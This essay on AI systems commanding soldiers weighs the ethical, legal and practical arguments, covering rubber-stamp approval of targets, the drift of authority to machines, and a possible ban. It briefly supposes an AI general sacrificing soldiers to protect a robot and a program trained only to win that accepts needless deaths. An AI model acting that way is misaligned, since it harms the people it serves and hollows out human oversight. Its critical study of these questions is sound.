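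Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, think that people in this position will improvise. When recommendations arrive faster than anyone can judge them, an officer may approve them in batches, accept them without proper checks, or change the settings so that fewer need approval. Approving a batch turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, whatever the regulations call it. This is separate from automation bias, since an officer who distrusts the software may do the same thing for lack of time. (Someone who has to approve a thousand targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, without sleep.)

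Hill and Gerras's main evidence is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people to bomb in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that users had only seconds to decide. They think the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, those commanders made the important decision. On either account, the person approving each strike may have decided very little.

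### Minotaur drift and lost skills

William Barry and Aaron Wilcox, in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, use the term "minotaur drift" for people gradually handing authority to a machine that was meant to have human oversight, because doing so is quicker. This can happen in a headquarters as well as when firing a weapon. An Army operations officer told one of them that a short-handed staff finds it easier "to edit than create". If software drafts every plan, the staff may end up correcting details in plans whose main idea they never chose.

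Barry and Wilcox want leaders to prevent drift in strategic decisions and to allow it at lower levels only deliberately. They also recommend deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, or hybrids that combine generative AI with explicit rules. Such software could calculate how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach its objective. They would keep purely generative planning tools away from the planning and supply staffs, where the tools might suppress new ideas.

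Limiting software to calculations would help, because people would still choose the objective. Making it deterministic is a weaker safeguard. A deterministic program can make the same mistake every time, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, people will check a consistent machine less often than an erratic one.

Drift also weakens the skills people need to resist it. Barry and Wilcox cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, which found that generative AI shifted their effort from solving problems to checking and assembling the AI's answers. On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow argued that telling soldiers to check a machine's information is useless if they never practise without the machine. Lushenko described a War College exercise in which one group planned without AI, another used it to look for omissions and a third used it from the start. He concluded that people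 need their own experience to recognise when the AI's output is nonsense.

Automation bias can become justified deference when soldiers lose skill by relying on a machine. In the worked example with one threat in ten people, the soldier was right to doubt the headset because the chance of a threat was only 35%. Suppose that years of relying on the headset have cut the soldier's own accuracy from 80% to 60%. The chance that the headset is right then rises to 58%, although the headset is no more accurate than before. The soldier now has good reason to believe the headset, but only because believing it too readily in the past weakened the soldier's own judgment.

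Sparrow pointed to airlines as an industry that has handled automation well. They train crews to consider that the instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills needed to check. For an infantry squad, that would mean regular exercises with the headsets switched off.

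## Is it wrong for a machine to send people into battle?

On the US Army War College podcast, Scharre asked whether there are tasks that only humans should do, even if machines could do them better. Sending soldiers to their deaths is an obvious candidate. Sparrow and Henschke find machine command troubling, but they also call the case for it "remarkably strong".

Software that tracks friendly units can stop troops from firing on their own side. Software that picks targets quickly gives the enemy less time to shoot, and commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk. A country with a just cause also has a moral reason to field the strongest force it can, and so a reason to field minotaurs if they beat centaurs.

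The argument from just cause is weaker than it looks, because the software gives an aggressor the same advantage and nearly every government thinks its cause is just. The argument gives a country good reason to match an enemy's minotaurs, but less reason to build them first if the enemy will then copy them.

The argument that commanders have a duty to protect their troops is harder to answer. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that a commander who turns down AI that could reasonably protect friendly forces accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety", and so is not innocent. Anyone who rejects minotaurs therefore has to explain why soldiers should bear the extra risk of slower human command.

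### Would a machine care about its soldiers?

Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI general that uses people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. They distinguish the worry that a machine would risk lives needlessly from the worry that it would risk lives at all. They think the first worry is about competence, and that evidence that minotaurs win battles with fewer casualties should eventually settle it.

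Such evidence would settle only part of the question. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of taking a hill and would lead to two soldiers' deaths, while another has a 95% chance and would lead to ten. Whether the eight extra deaths are needless depends on how much the hill matters. A program that always chose the second plan would usually succeed, but its success rate wouldn't show whether those deaths were needless. Someone has to decide how many more deaths to accept for a five-point increase in the chance of success, and a designer who trains the program only to win has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

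Humans in command do not always take care with soldiers' lives either. Saira Mohamed's *Cannon Fodder, or a Soldier’s Right to Life* (2023) describes hundreds of recent deaths of American service members in training and routine operations. Military investigations, congressional hearings and reporting by journalists found that these deaths were preventable. The government had put off maintenance, sent out ships with too few crew, or sent people on missions without adequate training.

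The law gives soldiers little protection from a commander that doesn't care about them, and this would also be true if the commander were a machine. According to the American Academy (2023), which hosted a talk by Mohamed, international humanitarian and criminal law sets out what states owe to civilians and enemy fighters, but has long treated a state's own soldiers as "expendable resources".

### Kant's objection and Pettit's

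A machine that never wasted a life would still be deciding who risks theirs. One objection to this comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people solely as means. Every commander uses soldiers as a means of taking a bridge or holding a road, but a commander can also respect them as people with purposes of their own. It is hard to see how a machine could. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* goes further, arguing that a machine is itself a mere means, so it seems wrong to let it decide how to treat persons. The article also points out that people can feel mercy and so choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. An officer might likewise call off a justified attack because the platoon has been through enough.

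The other objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if they can act as they wish only because someone powerful lets them, even if that person is kind. Laws do not make people unfree in this way when they result from public deliberation that tracks citizens' interests. Sparrow and Henschke are tempted to say that a machine's power is always arbitrary, because machines cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

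Pettit's objection seems easier to meet than Kant's, because armies can put checks on a machine's power. A program that followed published rules, and whose orders soldiers could appeal to an officer, might dominate a squad less than a sergeant who reasons fluently but answers to nobody. Filler notes that AI systems can record in detail the information they considered and the options they rejected, which would help with such appeals. But in combat, an appeal would often be too slow to stop the order.

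Sparrow and Henschke's main reply to both objections is that human commanders do the same things. By enlisting, soldiers accept that the army will use them for ends beyond their own, and human officers arguably already hold arbitrary power over them. Military necessity may also require commanders to give orders they could not justify in terms of the soldiers' own interests. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that command by machines is not very different ethically from command in general.

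### Is a machine commander like a human one?

Their reply shows that human command shares some of the faults of machine command, but it may also have merits that machine command lacks.

One possible merit of human command is that officers can give reasons. They often lack the time, but soldiers can usually assume that a reason exists and that they may hear it later. A language model can also produce a reason on request, so giving reasons no longer distinguishes people from machines as clearly as it did. But the model cannot answer for a reason that turns out to be bad. In the podcast episode with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow said that computers would never be "wracked by regret", stand trial for war crimes or be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. A program could write a letter to the family, but they would probably want to hear from someone who could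 have decided otherwise and has to live with the decision.

A program that commands soldiers also shares none of their danger. A lieutenant who leads a platoon over a ridge may be shot, so the soldiers have some evidence that the lieutenant thinks the advance is worth the risk. But a general at a distant headquarters risks very little, and armies accept that. The lack of shared danger therefore counts more against an AI squad leader than against an AI general.

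The comparison with human command is weakest on consent. Someone who enlisted ten years ago agreed to obey officers and probably never thought about obeying software. Later volunteers could agree to that if the army told them beforehand, but conscripts have not agreed to obey anyone.

Sparrow himself rejected a similar appeal to consent in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he considered the claim that autonomous weapons are acceptable if civilians in a war zone would rather face them than human troops. He called this consent a "red herring" because the civilians are choosing between two threats that someone else has forced on them. A conscript who would rather obey good software than a bad captain faces the same kind of choice. That preference is a reason to think the software is safer, but it is not consent. Sparrow and Henschke's point about enlistment therefore holds only for volunteers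 who knew what they were joining.

### Does machine command insult soldiers?

Sparrow and Henschke still sense that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. They write that humans are valuable in a way that machines are not, and that putting machines in charge of humans seems to express the idea that machines matter more, or are at least better.

*Robots and respect* develops this thought for autonomous weapons. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at them as persons. If a robot does the killing, nobody decides whether the target should live or die, so this relationship between persons is missing. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it can have that relationship with the people it kills without knowing who they are, as someone who fires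 a cruise missile can. Sparrow thought it was often more plausible to see the robot as a tool, which weakened his case.

Sparrow therefore fell back on convention. Mutilating a corpse is wrong, even though the dead person doesn't suffer, because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people in general think. He took public hostility to killer robots to show that most people think being killed by a robot means being treated "like vermin". He considered that enough to justify seeking an international ban.

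Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, replied that autonomous weapons convey the same attitude as accepted weapons. They added that if an army may send soldiers somewhere but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. This is a strong reply, since it would be odd to tell a bereaved family that respect had required the more dangerous option. It also applies to software that commands soldiers, because a soldier who is more likely to survive under it has some reason not to feel insulted by it.

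Obeying a machine is not always degrading. Pilots learn to follow a collision-avoidance alarm even when an air traffic controller tells them to do something else, and this doesn't imply that alarms matter more than pilots. Whether an order is degrading depends on its purpose. Sending soldiers ahead to protect an expensive robot would imply that the robot matters more than they do, which is the message Sparrow and Henschke fear, whether a program or a human officer gave the order.

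An argument from convention also depends on what people currently feel. According to the blog post *AI Ethics Says Slow Down*, a 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries found that unease about military AI was strongest for fully autonomous lethal force. That finding supports Sparrow's argument about killing better than an argument about command. Attitudes may also soften as people get used to the technology. On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow warned that this would not prove the old fears silly, since people may have stopped noticing what they lost.

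### Whom can the parents blame?

Sparrow and Henschke also imagine parents who learn that a machine sent their child to die in battle and who want to know whom to blame. Sparrow had raised the question of blame in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon took part in an atrocity. He concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, whether engineer, commander or machine. By 2023, he and Henschke expected the law, if not morality, to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible.

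Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks that people can also be morally to blame for what a machine does. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He was to blame for the murders, but his leaders were also to blame for keeping him on duty. Likewise, an officer who relies on a machine despite signs that it is unfit would be to blame for what it does.

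This works less well if there were no warning signs, as when a command system passes every reasonable test and then sends a platoon into a minefield. Filler would still hold the commander responsible, and compares the case to a US Navy captain who loses her command because of a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. That responsibility comes with the job. A dead soldier's parents would know who must answer for the death, but it wouldn't follow that anyone did wrong.

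Filler worries more that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", treating violence as something the system authorised instead of something they chose. Blame may then fall on operators who had no practical way to intervene.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as its handlers, like the handlers of combat dogs. A handler would help train the system, try to trick it to learn how it fails, and refuse to use it where it might do too much harm. The handler would then be responsible for what the system did. Wood admits that the comparison has limits. For example, networked software can repeat a mistake across many machines, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs.

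The proposal suits weapons better than it suits minotaurs, because in a minotaur team the machine gives the orders. A loader who takes orders from software cannot also be its handler. An officer could be, if he or she knew the system closely and had the time and authority to stop its orders. But the more the officer used that authority, the more the team would resemble a centaur. If the officer lacked it, the parents could still be told who the handler was, but nobody would control the system.

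### If machines may not command people, may they kill them?

Sparrow and Henschke warn those who reject machine command that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is difficult to see how it could be permissible to let machines kill people. A country that gave up minotaurs might then have to give up autonomous weapons as well.

One objection to this conclusion is that enemy soldiers are liable to attack, because by fighting they lose their usual protection against being killed. An army still owes its own soldiers care and some account of why it is risking their lives, and it owes the enemy much less.

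This breaks the link if Pettit's objection to machine command is right, because that objection concerns power over people one governs, and shooting at enemies is not governing them. The link still holds if Kant's objection is right. On Nagel's view, soldiers owe respect even to enemies they may kill, so the enemies' liability to attack would not excuse killing them disrespectfully.

Consent makes machine command easier to justify than machine killing, because volunteers have agreed to take orders but the enemy has not agreed to be shot. It therefore supports banning autonomous weapons and allowing minotaurs, and does not help someone who wants the opposite policy.

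### Distrust, recruitment and the decision to go to war

Civilians could also lose trust in an army under machine command. On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke expected people to distrust an invading force if they knew that AI was making its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed the laws of war and had come on a humanitarian mission. Sparrow was less sure, since AI might win people over by reducing civilian deaths. But he thought it would not help an occupying army if a soldier at a checkpoint, asked why he was there, replied, "A computer told me to be here." These are guesses about public opinion, and Henschke allowed that the distrust might fade as people became familiar with AI.

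Soldiers may dislike machine command too. On the podcast with Scharre, Sparrow predicted that many would feel ordered around by machines and find it "very alienating". If so, volunteer armies could have trouble recruiting, and perhaps more trouble keeping officers who have spent their careers learning to make command decisions. But some recruits may prefer whichever army gives them the best chance of surviving.

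Sparrow also thought that "Invade this territory" or "Win this war" was the wrong level of decision to give to AI. With an order that broad, the machine would have to decide how many lives each part of the victory was worth. His position is more cautious than that of the 2023 article, in which civilian leaders might set an AI general's war objectives.

Filler is concerned with how AI might influence the decision whether to fight. If a system predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, leaders could feel compelled by it to strike first, although the choice is still theirs. A single percentage can also hide how uncertain the forecast is, and uncertainty has often been a reason for restraint. Soldiers in an infantry squad may also come to treat a system's advice as orders, but when leaders do so, it could start a war.

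### What would it take to reject minotaurs?

Sparrow and Henschke say that societies that reject machine command have three urgent tasks: to build robots that can do the physical work, to clarify and strengthen the moral intuitions against machine command, and to consider whether an international ban on minotaur teams, or on their use in certain roles, is desirable or even feasible.

Rules about weapons would only partly achieve this. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Wood quotes it. National Defense University's *Controlling Command* describes the policy as requiring autonomous systems to operate under human authority. A requirement for judgment over force could apply to a gun crew whose targets come from software, but it would not obviously apply to a program that orders a driver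 to take supplies down a mined road, because the driver is not using force against anyone. The ban Sparrow sought in 2016 was likewise on machines that kill.

Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* reports that international discussions on autonomous weapons and responsible military AI are struggling. It calls for a broader range of rules, partly because of battlefield management systems such as Russia's Svod, which appears to combine reports from drones, sensors and troops into one picture for commanders. Such software could come to direct soldiers without firing a weapon itself.

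A treaty against minotaurs would also be hard to enforce. A state could formally comply by having an officer approve every order the software drafts, and other countries could not easily tell whether that officer ever rejected one. An army could check its own officers more easily. It could require a named officer to answer for every order that puts soldiers in danger, and count how often those officers change the software's plans. But as Sparrow and Henschke point out, each country would still have to decide what to do if others started fielding minotaurs.
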